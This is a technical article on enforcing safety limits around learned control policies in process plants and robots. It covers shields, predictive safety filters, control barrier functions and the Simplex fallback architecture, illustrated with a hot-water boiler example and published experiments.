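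ξ · (d − d_m) / (d_M − d_m)

where d_m is the minimum gap and ξ sets the top speed of approach. If ξ is 20 cm a second, d_M is 10 cm and d_m is 2 cm, the gap may close at 10 cm a second when it is 6 cm wide and not at all when it is 2 cm wide. The arm therefore slows down before it reaches the limit.

In simulation, the uncorrected policy learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions, whereas the corrected ones never collided. The projection added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond training step. When the researchers moved the policies to the real arm, the uncorrected policy knocked over a balloon in its way, and the corrected one went around it. They also trained a policy on a simpler task from scratch on the real arm for six hours, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never touched the cake.

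The result depends on correct constraints and an accurate estimate of the obstacle's position. Pham and colleagues located the obstacle with a camera and printed markers, and they note that errors in perception or in the model of the arm would weaken the protection.

They also compared ways of training the network on corrected steps. When it trained only on the corrected actions, it never learned to reach the target. It learned fastest when it trained on its own requested action with a penalty and then on the corrected action without one. Krasowski and colleagues saw a similar failure with discrete PPO and random replacement. After training on the executed actions, the policy needed correction on 82% of steps, compared with 2% after training on its own requested actions.

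The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, which estimates future reward, learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe one the policy requested. This suits SAC, which can learn from actions that something else chose, better than PPO, which assumes that its data come from its own current policy, an assumption that corrected actions violate. In the benchmark, following the advice made almost no difference with SAC. On a plant, the advice matters only if the policy keeps learning after installation.

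### Testing actions in a data centre's digital twin

The two heaters' limits are simple sums, but a data centre's temperature limits depend on how air and water move through the building. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, by researchers in Singapore and at Alibaba, therefore combines projection with a digital twin. Several trained policies each propose an action for the cooling system. The program simulates each proposal in the twin, starting from the latest sensor readings, and projects any that would break a limit. It then selects the best candidate, which an expert can approve, change or replace with a more cautious strategy before anything reaches the equipment.

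The limits require the air entering the servers to be between 18 and 27 °C, with a relative humidity of 30–60%. After calibration against records from a real data centre, the twin predicted the cooling plant's total power use with an average error of 1.9%. A policy that controlled the air handlers saved 3.1% of the energy, and one that also set the temperature of the chilled water saved 4.1%. Both policies kept the air within the limits throughout.

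However, these results come from the twin, not the live cooling system. The researchers also trained the policies in the twin, so the test can't reveal errors in the twin that the policies may have learned to exploit. Updating the twin with live sensor data reduces this risk where there are sensors, and expert review may catch some of the remaining errors. The researchers acknowledge that projection can reduce performance, and they prefer policies that seldom need it.

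### When every step passes the check

Even with a perfect model, a check can approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose that every 15 minutes, the enforcement layer for the example boiler predicts the tank's temperature 15 minutes ahead, as the chiller program did for its sensors, and checks it against the limit of 85 °C. The policy tries to start the boiler when the tank is at 70 °C. The layer predicts that the tank will reach 71.5 °C by the next check, far below the limit, so it passes the command unchanged.

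The next nine checks also pass. After two and a half hours, the tank is at 85 °C. As before, the temperature limit forbids "on" and the minimum run forbids "off". A mask would remove both actions, projection would have no solution, and replacement would have no safe action to substitute. If the layer prioritizes the minimum run, the tank reaches 88 °C.

Checking an hour ahead would only make the conflict appear earlier, an hour and three-quarters after the start, when the tank is at 80.5 °C. The layer had to reject the start itself, which requires checking all three hours of the run. Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark avoided this problem because its safe set already excluded every state without a safe way to continue.

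## Checking where an action leads

The safe set consists of the states from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps every limit satisfied from then on. If the boiler starts when the example tank is at 70 °C, the tank reaches 76 °C an hour later. It is still within its limits but outside the safe set, because the rest of the boiler's compulsory run will heat it past 85 °C. With the boiler off, a tank at 76 °C is in the safe set because it can cool.

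Given a safe set S, an enforcement layer only has to pass actions that lead to another state in S and replace those that don't. A safe replacement always exists, because every state in S has at least one permitted action that keeps the system in S. Control engineers call a set with this property controlled invariant, and finding one is the hard part.

### The boiler example solved

Each start commits the example boiler to three hours of heating at 6 °C an hour, and each stop to two hours of cooling at 4 °C an hour. Between these commitments, the policy is free to switch, and four rules keep the tank between 45 and 85 °C:

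| Boiler | Action | Permitted if the tank is | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off and rested | Start | at or below 67 °C | Three hours of heating add 18 °C |
| Off and rested | Stay off | at or above 49 °C | One hour of cooling takes away 4 °C |
| On, minimum run complete | Stop | at or above 53 °C | Two hours of cooling take away 8 °C |
| On, minimum run complete | Keep running | at or below 79 °C | One hour of heating adds 6 °C |

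These rules always leave the policy at least one permitted action while the tank is between 45 and 85 °C. When the boiler is off and rested, the policy may start it at 67 °C or below and leave it off at 49 °C or above. When the boiler has completed its minimum run, the policy may keep it running at 79 °C or below and stop it at 53 °C or above. In both cases, the two options together cover the whole range. The policy cannot switch the boiler during a commitment, but the rule for starting or stopping has already ensured that the tank stays within its limits until the commitment ends. The policy can then switch again, and the same reasoning applies.

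If the policy requests a boiler start when the tank is at 70 °C, the layer returns "off". An hour later, the tank has cooled to 66 °C and the layer passes the same request, which heats the tank to 84 °C.

The proof works because the permitted ranges overlap. Suppose the lower limit were 65 °C instead of 45 °C. A rested boiler could still start only at or below 67 °C, but it could stay off only at or above 69 °C, so a tank at 68 °C would have no permitted choice. The layer would have to keep the tank from getting there, so it would have to forbid a stop at 76 °C, because two hours of rest would bring the tank to 68 °C. A tank at 72 °C with a rested boiler would also be outside the safe set, since the boiler can't start and an hour of cooling leads to 68 °C. Each exclusion can lead to others, so the designer has to repeat the search until it finds nothing new to exclude. The states that remain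 are the safe set.

### Shields

A computer can do this search. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use it to build an enforcement layer that they call a shield. Their example is also a hot-water tank, though the limits concern its level. It holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw 0 to 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The construction has five steps:

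1. Engineers write the limits in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is always below 100. A program translates the formulas into an automaton, a finite list of states and transitions that includes an error state for broken limits.
2. They describe the plant in a second automaton, the abstraction. It can be coarse, but it must include everything the real plant might do. The tank's abstraction contains the ranges of flow but not the heater's energy use, which the policy can learn by itself.
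3. The program combines the two automata into a game. On each turn, the environment chooses what the sensors will show and the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if a limit breaks. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The program finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. This winning region is the safe set.
5. In operation, the shield passes an action if it leads to the winning region, and otherwise substitutes one that does.

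For the tank, the resulting shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. These rules have the same form as the boiler's.

A shield can also act before the policy, as a mask. A shield placed after the policy works even if the policy is already trained and its inner workings can't be inspected. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one.

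Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always has a safe action available and that it blocks an action only if some plant that fits the abstraction could break a limit afterwards, whatever the controller did. This is a worst-case standard, so a surge of water that happens once in ten years restricts the policy as much as one that happens daily.

The guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything the plant can do. If the plant does something else, that counts as a win for the controller in the game, because the shield only has to work on plants that fit the abstraction. Suppose a new pump delivers 3 litres a second. The shield would still permit an opening at 93 litres, and if nobody drew water, the level would reach 102 litres in a tank that holds 100. The shield also relies on correct level readings.

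The game can become too large to be practical. It grows with the complexity of the rules and the abstraction. Fifty sensors with ten possible readings each would give 10⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to list. Engineers can make the game smaller by leaving out parts of the plant that don't affect the limits.

### Predictive safety filters

At each step, a predictive safety filter looks for one way to reach safety after the action the policy has just requested, so it does not have to compute the whole safe set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter based on the mathematics of model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model of the plant. The filter starts with a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, called the terminal set, such as a region around a stable operating point. It also needs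 a simple controller that keeps the plant safe once it reaches that set.

If a is the policy's action, x₀ the present state and f the model, the filter looks for a plan of N actions u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that will

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every uᵢ and xᵢ within its limits, and x_N in the terminal set

The steps in operation are:

1. If a plan exists that begins with a itself, the filter passes a unchanged.
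2. If plans exist but none begins with a, the filter sends the first action of the plan that starts closest to a.
3. If no plan of N steps exists, the filter looks for a plan one step shorter, then two steps shorter at the next control step, and so on. The remainder of the last successful plan always provides one.
4. If the remaining plan runs out, the plant is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

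The equipment carries out only the first action of a plan before the filter searches for a new one, so the plant may run for months without carrying out a complete backup plan. The third step works because, if the model is exact, the first action brings the plant to the state predicted in the old plan, so the rest of that plan still leads to the terminal set.

For the boiler, the terminal set could consist of every state in which the policy is free to switch and the tank is between 45 and 85 °C. The four rules are the simple controller. A plan of five hourly decisions is long enough, and the filter can try all 32 sequences of "on" and "off". If the policy requests a start at 70 °C, every plan that begins with "on" must continue heating for three hours and reach 88 °C, so the filter finds no valid plan among them. It does find several that begin with "off". At 67 °C, it finds a valid plan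 that begins with "on", in which the tank heats to 85 °C over three hours and then cools to 77 °C over two. In this example, the five-hour filter permits the same actions as the four rules.

Without the terminal set, the filter could again check too short a period. A one-hour plan from 70 °C ends at 76 °C, which is within the limits, but the terminal condition rejects it because it ends in the middle of a compulsory run.

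Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. The policy had to learn to swing it from hanging to upright with limited motor power, without ever going more than 5° past upright. At first the filter had data only from around the hanging position, but it updated its model after each attempt. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of operation, the pendulum reached upright without having broken a limit. The filter intervened less as its model improved. The same learning policy without the filter broke the limits.

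The guarantee holds only if a valid plan exists when the filter is first switched on, the terminal set is safe, and control is strong enough to pull the plant back towards a plan after a small deviation. The model's error must also stay within a bound that the filter's margins can cover. If that bound holds only with some probability, the guarantee is also only probabilistic.

### Control barrier functions

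A control barrier function replaces the search for a plan with a limit on how fast the plant may approach the edge of the safe set. Engineers write the safe set as all states x for which h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function that falls to zero at the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require each action u to satisfy

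ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

This method suits commands that can vary continuously, so suppose an adjustable heater of up to 50 kW replaces the boiler. The tank's temperature T changes by 0.2u − 4 °C an hour, where u is the power in kilowatts. For the upper limit, let h = 85 − T and let α multiply h by 0.5. The condition becomes

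0.2u − 4 ≤ 0.5 × (85 − T), or u ≤ 20 + 2.5 × (85 − T)

| Tank (°C) | Fastest permitted rise (°C an hour) | Highest permitted power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 6 | 50 (full power) |
| 75 | 5 | 45 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| 83 | 1 | 25 |
| 85 | 0 | 20 |
| 87 | −1 | 15 |

If the policy requests full power all day, heating slows from 73 °C onward. The gap to the 85 °C limit shrinks by at most a fixed proportion each hour, so the tank's temperature keeps approaching the limit but never passes it. In general, h can't fall below h(0)·e^(−0.5t), which is always positive.

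Other conditions on ḣ are less practical. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would also keep the tank safe, but it would forbid any heating. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that ḣ ≥ 0 is needed only at the edge. But a controller that acts only there would run the heater at full power up to 85 °C and then suddenly cut it. Ames and colleagues note that such abrupt control laws can make actuators switch rapidly back and forth.

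To choose the action, the filter solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

minimise ½‖u − a‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a projection, but the permitted set shrinks as the plant approaches the edge. The constraint is linear because the method assumes the plant has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which a command's effect is proportional to its size. With only one constraint and no limits on u, a simple formula gives the answer without a search. For the heater, the answer is the lower of the requested power and the highest permitted power.

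Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain the theorem behind the method in *Control Barrier Functions*. If h meets certain technical conditions and every state has an available action that satisfies the inequality, then any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the plant in the safe set. If noise or a small model error pushes the plant out, obeying the same inequality brings it back. At 87 °C, for example, the permitted power is low enough for the tank to cool by 1 °C an hour.

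The method doesn't find the safe set by itself, so someone has to supply a suitable h. For the on/off boiler, h = 85 − T fails because at 76 °C with two hours of compulsory heating left, no available action can slow the rise. A function that works for the upper limit is

h = 85 − T − 6m

where m is the number of hours left in the minimum run. At 76 °C with m = 2, h is −3, which correctly places the tank outside the safe set. Finding h is harder when a command acts indirectly, as when a heater first warms a thick metal wall that then warms the water. The heater's power then has no immediate effect on the rate at which the water warms, and the condition has to include how that rate itself changes. In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the design of barrier functions for such systems with limited actuators an open question.

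The theorem also applies to continuous control, but a real layer acts at intervals. If the heater's layer updated its command only every three hours, it would allow full power at 73 °C, and the tank would reach 91 °C by the next update.

### When the model is wrong

All three constructions predict what the plant will do, so their guarantees depend on the prediction. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that a filter's guarantee holds only when its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set are valid. The boiler's 67 °C rule, for example, fails if the boiler heats the tank faster than 6 °C an hour.

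Engineers usually deal with this by adding a margin. If they know that the boiler heats the tank by at most 7 °C an hour and that the tank cools by at most 6 °C an hour, they can permit a start only at or below 64 °C and a stop only at or above 57 °C. With similar changes to the other two rules, the permitted ranges still overlap, so the proof still works. Larger errors require larger margins, and if the margins are large enough, the ranges no longer overlap.

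Predictive filters use margins that grow with each step of the plan, because errors accumulate. In the pendulum test, the limits were 2% tighter than the real ones at the first predicted step and about 38% tighter at the twentieth. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any such tightening, the filter is safe if the model error is small enough. To find out how small, they suggest running many simulations and reducing the permitted error until none of them breaks a limit. The guarantee then depends partly on testing and shares its weaknesses.

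The error estimate can be wrong. The pendulum's model was a Bayesian linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of chosen functions and estimates the uncertainty of the fit. Schoellig and colleagues warn that this type of model is overconfident if the chosen functions can't represent the real dynamics. A filter might then leave too small a margin where the model is inaccurate.

A small error can leave a predictive filter without a valid plan, because the plant is not quite in the state the previous plan predicted. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery mechanism for this case. The mechanism solves a second problem with softened limits, which always has a solution, and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. This makes the filter more robust, but the plant may be outside its limits during the recovery.

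For barrier functions, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, began to work out what happens when the plant differs from its model. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, the robotics paper behind the "post-processing safety filter" mentioned earlier, gives a simple bound for a limit on speed. If α multiplies h by λ, and the predicted rate of change is wrong by at most δ, then

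h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))

In the long run, the plant can therefore exceed its limit by at most δ/λ. This bound also applies to the adjustable heater, whose condition has the same form. If the tank warms 1 °C an hour faster than the model predicts, the excess is at most 1/0.5 = 2 °C, so the tank could settle at 87 °C. Engineers could set the filter's limit at 83 °C to compensate. They could also raise λ, but the tank could then approach the limit faster, leaving the filter less time to correct for a late sensor reading.

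### Filters on a robot arm and a humanoid

The robotics paper, from July 2026, tests its filter on real machines. Researchers at the CNRS-AIST Joint Robotics Laboratory in Japan used barrier functions to limit joint positions, joint speeds and collisions between parts of the robot, and limited motor torque directly. One of the filter's two variants changes the policy's torque commands as little as possible, and the other does the same for the resulting accelerations. Both estimate outside forces and model errors from the robot's motion and correct for them.

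The arm was a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 with a publicly available policy trained without safety limits. In normal use, it moved back and forth between two targets 200 mm apart. The filter made no measurable difference to this motion, and statistical tests put any added deviation from the policy's usual path below 0.5 mm. The researchers then started the arm from the manufacturer's default position, which the policy had not been trained for. Without the filter, a joint went past its limit and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. Either variant of the filter kept the joint within its limit.

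The humanoid was a Unitree H1 with 19 joints. Its walking policy had been trained for safety with a method that randomly ends training runs when the robot breaks a limit. The researchers ran the robot for about a minute in each mode and counted violations per second across all joints:

| Limit | Policy alone | With torque variant | With acceleration variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
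| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision between parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque variant cut violations by 92%. In simulation, the policy alone broke limits 3.14 times a second, and both variants reduced this to zero.

Almost all of the improvement on the real robot came from torque. A torque limit is an action constraint, so simple clipping could have enforced it too. The filter did little to enforce the speed limit, which is a state constraint. Speed violations fell slightly with one variant and rose slightly with the other, and with only a minute of data for each, the differences may be due to chance. The policy's training had covered torque and position but not joint speed. Because torque was covered, the 8.97 torque violations are a second strong piece of evidence that safety training alone was not enough on this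 robot.

Model error probably explains most of the remaining violations. The mass in the manufacturer's model file was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. The researchers partly corrected the file by adding known masses, then used the same model to train the policy and run the filter. The filter's estimate of outside forces also lags slightly, which matters when a foot hits the ground. The acceleration variant depends more on the model than the torque variant does. It matched the policy's intended accelerations 14% better than the torque variant in simulation, but only 1% better on the real robot.

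Further tests took place only in simulation because of the risk to the robot. In 200 trials with a command to walk fast, every run of the unfiltered policy ended when the robot broke a limit, 84% of the time at a joint and 16% through a collision. Clipping the torques made no difference. With the filter, the robot broke no limits and kept going for a median of about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.6, but every trial ended in a fall, which the filter had no rule to prevent. These trials are better evidence for the barrier functions than the violation counts on the real robot, because the filter prevented violations that clipping did not.

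On rough ground, the limits sometimes conflicted, leaving the optimisation without a solution in about 5% of cases with the torque variant and 11% with the acceleration variant. When this happened, the researchers either damped the joints' motion until a solution existed again or returned temporarily to the policy with clipped torques. Neither response preserves the guarantee, and the choice between them made no significant difference to how long the robot stayed up. The median time was 10 to 11 seconds for every controller, including the policy without a filter.

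### From robots to process plants

These experiments involved robots, and their violation rates don't transfer to a boiler or a reactor, but checking an action there also depends on the model. The equations for a robot's motion are well established and its mass is easy to measure, but the model was still wrong by more than a tenth. A plant model that has to account for fouling, changing feedstock or unmeasured demand may well be less accurate.

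Computing time should be less of a problem. The humanoid's filter took about 0.35 milliseconds of each 2.5-millisecond control cycle. A filter at a plant that changes its setpoints every five minutes has far longer to solve a harder problem. But plants often have dead time, so the filter may have to predict the effects of commands it has already sent as well as the new one.

A filter also needs a fallback for when its optimisation has no solution. On many plants, it can hand over to a conventional controller, but only if that controller can still keep the plant safe starting from its current state. The filter must therefore hand over before the plant leaves the safe set.

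A policy that respects the limits may still fail to do its job. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested filters on simulated robot arms that handled objects while another object moved around the table. The policies completed 91% of their tasks on average without a filter, but only 4% with a barrier-function filter. The researchers attribute such failures to the filter pushing the arm off its intended path, into situations the policy had never seen. Their own filter slows or stops the arm along its planned path and always has a verified stopping motion ready. The policies completed about 70% of tasks with this filter.

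These policies learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning, but a correction can also put a plant policy in an unfamiliar state. The permitted action nearest to the policy's choice isn't always the one it can best continue from. However, a plant may have no equivalent of braking, because an exothermic reaction keeps producing heat while the controller waits.

Tests closer to process control are still limited. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026) computes in advance which combinations of state and action are safe, then projects each of the policy's actions onto that set. On a physical laboratory rig with a single moving axis, the policy explored safely and its training converged, but the rig is far simpler than a plant with dozens of interacting variables. *DEPLOY-RL* covers more realistic processes, but only in simulation and without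 filtering each action. Its fallback controller plans with limits tightened by 15%, the same kind of margin that a predictive filter needs. There appears to be no published trial of a shield, a predictive safety filter or a barrier-function filter around a learned policy on a working process plant.

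## Why enforcement is kept separate from the policy

Plants that run learned policies have mostly relied on fixed limits, existing interlocks and a fallback to the old controller. These are simpler than shields and predictive filters, and all sit outside the policy. Engineers could instead rely on constrained training alone, or build a projection into the network as its last step. The case for a separate component rests on four claims: engineers can verify a small fixed rule but can't yet verify a large network to the same standard; separate parts are less likely to fail together; limits can change without retraining; and operators need a boundary they own. In most plants these claims justify separation, but each holds only under certain conditions.

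### Verifying a small rule

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting example to show how a small verified component can make an unverified program safe to use. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly, but a faster one is too complex to verify. The verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program runs past a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is. The component can be verified because checking that a list is sorted is much simpler than sorting it.

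Control commands are harder to check, because no quick test can show that a valve command is the right one. Sha argues that the check only has to establish whether the plant would still be recoverable after the command. If the command might lead to instability, the enforcement layer rejects it. Otherwise, the layer allows it without proof that it is right. Sha compares this to a hospital pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify that the patient will use the button correctly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

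The four rules for the example boiler are short enough to prove by hand, and an engineer can test the program that applies them at every boundary. A policy with 50 inputs and thousands of weights cannot be checked this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would certify advanced controllers by concentrating verification on the monitor, the backup controller and the switching logic. The main controller could then be a neural network or even a human pilot.

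However, verifying a rule's code doesn't show that the rule suits the plant, so checking the code behind the 67 °C rule would not reveal that somebody had installed a larger boiler. The enforcement layer isn't always small, either. A predictive filter contains a plant model and an optimiser, and the chiller program screened its actions with ten neural networks. Verifying those could be about as hard as verifying a policy. The claim that enforcement is easier to verify is therefore strongest for clocks and range checks, and weaker for the predictions that state constraints need.

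Some policies are also small. In the work on the marine reactor's cooling loop, a readable decision tree approximated the policy. If such a tree ran the plant well enough by itself, engineers could verify it directly, and this reason for a separate layer would mostly disappear.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. Even a neural network could therefore serve as the fallback, provided the check itself is correct. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

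### When the policy and the layer fail together

An earlier example combined a policy with a layer that missed one dangerous request in a thousand, for a combined rate of 0.000006 failures an hour. That calculation assumed that the two fail independently. Suppose both also read one temperature sensor, which fails dangerously once in ten years, or 0.0000114 times an hour, and each such failure defeats both. The total becomes

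0.000006 + 0.0000114 = 0.0000174 an hour

which is almost three times as high. A layer that missed only one request in a million would bring the total down to 0.0000114 and no further, because the sensor now accounts for nearly all of it.

In the example tank, suppose the sensor sticks at 60 °C just as the policy starts the boiler. The layer allows the start because 60 is below 67. Three hours later the tank is at 78 °C, but the reading is still 60, so the policy may keep the boiler running as long as heat is cheap. The layer allows that too, because the reading is below 79. The tank goes over its limit during the fifth hour. Both programs have worked as designed, and having separate teams write them doesn't prevent this failure because both rely on the same sensor.

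A plausibility check would catch this fault by rejecting the reading if it hasn't changed after the boiler has run for an hour. But a sensor that always reads 5 °C too low would pass, because its reading still rises by the expected 6 °C an hour. The layer would permit a start when the sensor reads 67 °C, and the tank would heat from an actual 72 °C to 90 °C.

If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The enforcement layer can use the hotter reading for the upper limit and the colder one for the lower limit, which narrows the operating range. With three sensors it can take the middle value, but that value may still be wrong if a technician calibrated all three against the same faulty reference. A separate thermostat, with its own probe and a direct connection to the boiler's power supply, protects against a wrong reading better than any improvement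 to the layer's code.

The policy and the enforcement layer can also interfere with each other on a shared computer. Sha says engineers need to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design allows for. An earlier report, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), describes a design in which each module normally has its own area of memory and the safety unit can have a higher priority for processor time. With that priority, a policy stuck in a loop can't keep the enforcement layer from running.

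It is harder to keep the policy and the enforcement layer from sharing assumptions. The humanoid robot's policy and filter used the same incorrect model of the robot's mass. At a plant, engineers might use the same simulator to train the policy and to derive the layer's rules. If the simulator left out an undocumented timer in the boiler, neither the policy nor the rules would account for it.

Sha and colleagues point out that running identical software on several computers gives no defence against design errors, because every copy has them. Simply adding a different program does not solve the problem either. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides on an earlier paper by Sha, Foo summarises the finding that dividing development effort among several versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. The system needs a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical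 functions going. A second neural network, trained on the same logs to supervise the first, would add variety but do little to provide that core.

### Changing the limits

If an inspector lowers the example tank's upper limit from 85 to 80 °C, an engineer has to change two numbers in the four rules. The highest starting temperature falls from 67 to 62 °C, and the highest temperature at which the boiler may keep running falls from 79 to 74 °C. The permitted ranges still overlap, so the proof still holds. A policy that had learned the old limit through its reward would need retraining and retesting.

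When a site's operating limits change, updating the enforcement layer is a quick way to keep the plant safe. The old policy may then perform badly, because it keeps outputting actions that the layer has to correct, so the plant may still need a retrained policy.

Hand-written logic can be hard to change, too. Sha and colleagues recount an anecdote in which a research department improved yield and quality on a pilot plant with new setpoints and a minor change to the processing sequence. The full-scale plant never adopted the change. Its sequence ran on several hundred lines of controller code, the technician who had written them was gone, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process. An enforcement layer could become just as hard to change if nobody maintains it.

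Operators also learn some things too late for training. If a pump is due for repair this afternoon, they may want a lower flow limit until evening. They can set one if the limit is a number on their screen, but not if it is implicit in a network's weights. This control also lets them set limits that are much too tight or switch the policy off for no good reason. Plants generally accept this, since the operators have to deal with the consequences of a bad command.

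### Google's data centres in 2018

In 2016, Google began using a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators. The operators learned from it but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions, and sent its chosen action to the site.

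The system had eight safeguards:

1. The program estimated how confident it was in each action and dropped those with low confidence.
2. It checked the chosen action against limits that the operators had defined, and the local control system then checked it again against its own limits.
3. The system monitored continuously for violations.
4. If a violation occurred, control switched automatically to a neutral state.
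5. Such switches were gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
6. The cloud program and the site stayed in constant communication.
7. The old rules remained available as a backup.
8. Operators could override the program at any time.

The two checks in the second safeguard protected against different failures. The local system could have caught a fault in the cloud program or a message corrupted on the way. But both checks probably relied on many of the same sensors, so a drifting thermometer could have caused errors in both. The fourth safeguard acted only after a violation, which is reasonable for a slightly warm server room but not for a reactor.

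Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level at launch and around 30% better after nine months. These are the developer's own figures, measured against past performance. Later chiller trials, which alternated controllers from day to day, found smaller savings. Google had also deliberately confined the program to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings as a result. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured, and could do so without giving up the local check.

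### The Simplex architecture

The Google system kept its old rules as a backup. Simplex, which Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is a general design for that arrangement. It has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Its original purpose was to let engineers safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems without shutting them down. In one demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited audience members to insert bugs into a program balancing a pendulum, and the fallback controller kept the pendulum upright.

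Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Learned policies fit the role of the complex controller in the Simplex architecture well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still centres its proposal for operating them on Simplex. It stresses that the fallback controller needn't be as capable as the complex one. For example, a fallback for a chiller plant can waste energy as long as it keeps the water cold.

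*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every limit. A set R of admissible states is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from any state in R, keeps the plant in R from then on. Recoverability is stricter than membership of the safe set, which requires only that some sequence of permitted actions would keep the plant within its limits, even if the fallback controller would not take those actions.

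Suppose the example tank's fallback controller starts the boiler only at or below 48 °C, and the tank is at 48.5 °C with a rested boiler. This state is in the safe set because starting the boiler now would keep the tank warm enough. But the fallback waits an hour, and the tank falls to 44.5 °C. A controller that has worked for years may have gaps like this if it never brought the plant to such states. A learned policy could reach them in the first week, so engineers have to test the fallback from the states that the policy visits.

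### What triggers a handover

The decision module has to act before the plant leaves the recoverable set, so a common method is to shrink the set by the furthest the plant can move in one time step. If the tank's adjustable heater can raise the temperature by 6 °C an hour and the module checks every 15 minutes, the margin is 1.5 °C and the fallback takes over at 83.5 °C instead of 85 °C. If the fallback needs half an hour to take effect, the margin grows by another 3 °C and the fallback has to take over at 80.5 °C.

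A fixed margin is simple but usually larger than necessary, because the tank rarely heats at full speed. The alternative is to calculate in real time every state the plant could reach before the next check, and to switch if any lies outside the recoverable set. This gives the policy more freedom, but it needs a good model and the calculation must finish in the time available.

Other triggers don't depend on the plant's state, such as a missed policy deadline, a failed sensor, an operator pressing a button or a dropped connection. If the policy runs in the cloud, the site can't wait for a message that control has ended, because the failure that ended it may also have blocked the message. The local controller therefore needs a timer. If the policy normally sends a command every five minutes, the fallback might take over after ten minutes without one, during which the example boiler can heat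 the tank by 1 °C. Repeating the last command indefinitely could leave the boiler on.

### Smooth transfer

A fallback controller that has been idle may start with a jolt. While the policy is in control, the sum of past gaps in the fallback's integral term has no connection with what the heater is doing. Suppose the setpoint is 70 °C, the tank is at 72 °C and the policy is running the heater at 30 kW. With a gain of 5 kW per degree, the PID controller's proportional term is

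5 × (70 − 72) = −10 kW

If the integral term is zero, the controller switches the heater off at once. Engineers avoid this sudden change by setting the integral term to 40 kW at handover, a method called bumpless transfer. The first output is then 40 − 10 = 30 kW, the same as the policy's last command, and the controller moves gradually towards its setpoint from there.

How the fallback takes over from the policy should depend on the reason for the handover. A smooth start from the policy's last command is right when an operator ends a trial under normal conditions, but it can be wrong if that command was the problem. If the tank is at 84 °C and the heater is at full power, a smooth start would prolong the danger, so the fallback should cut the power immediately.

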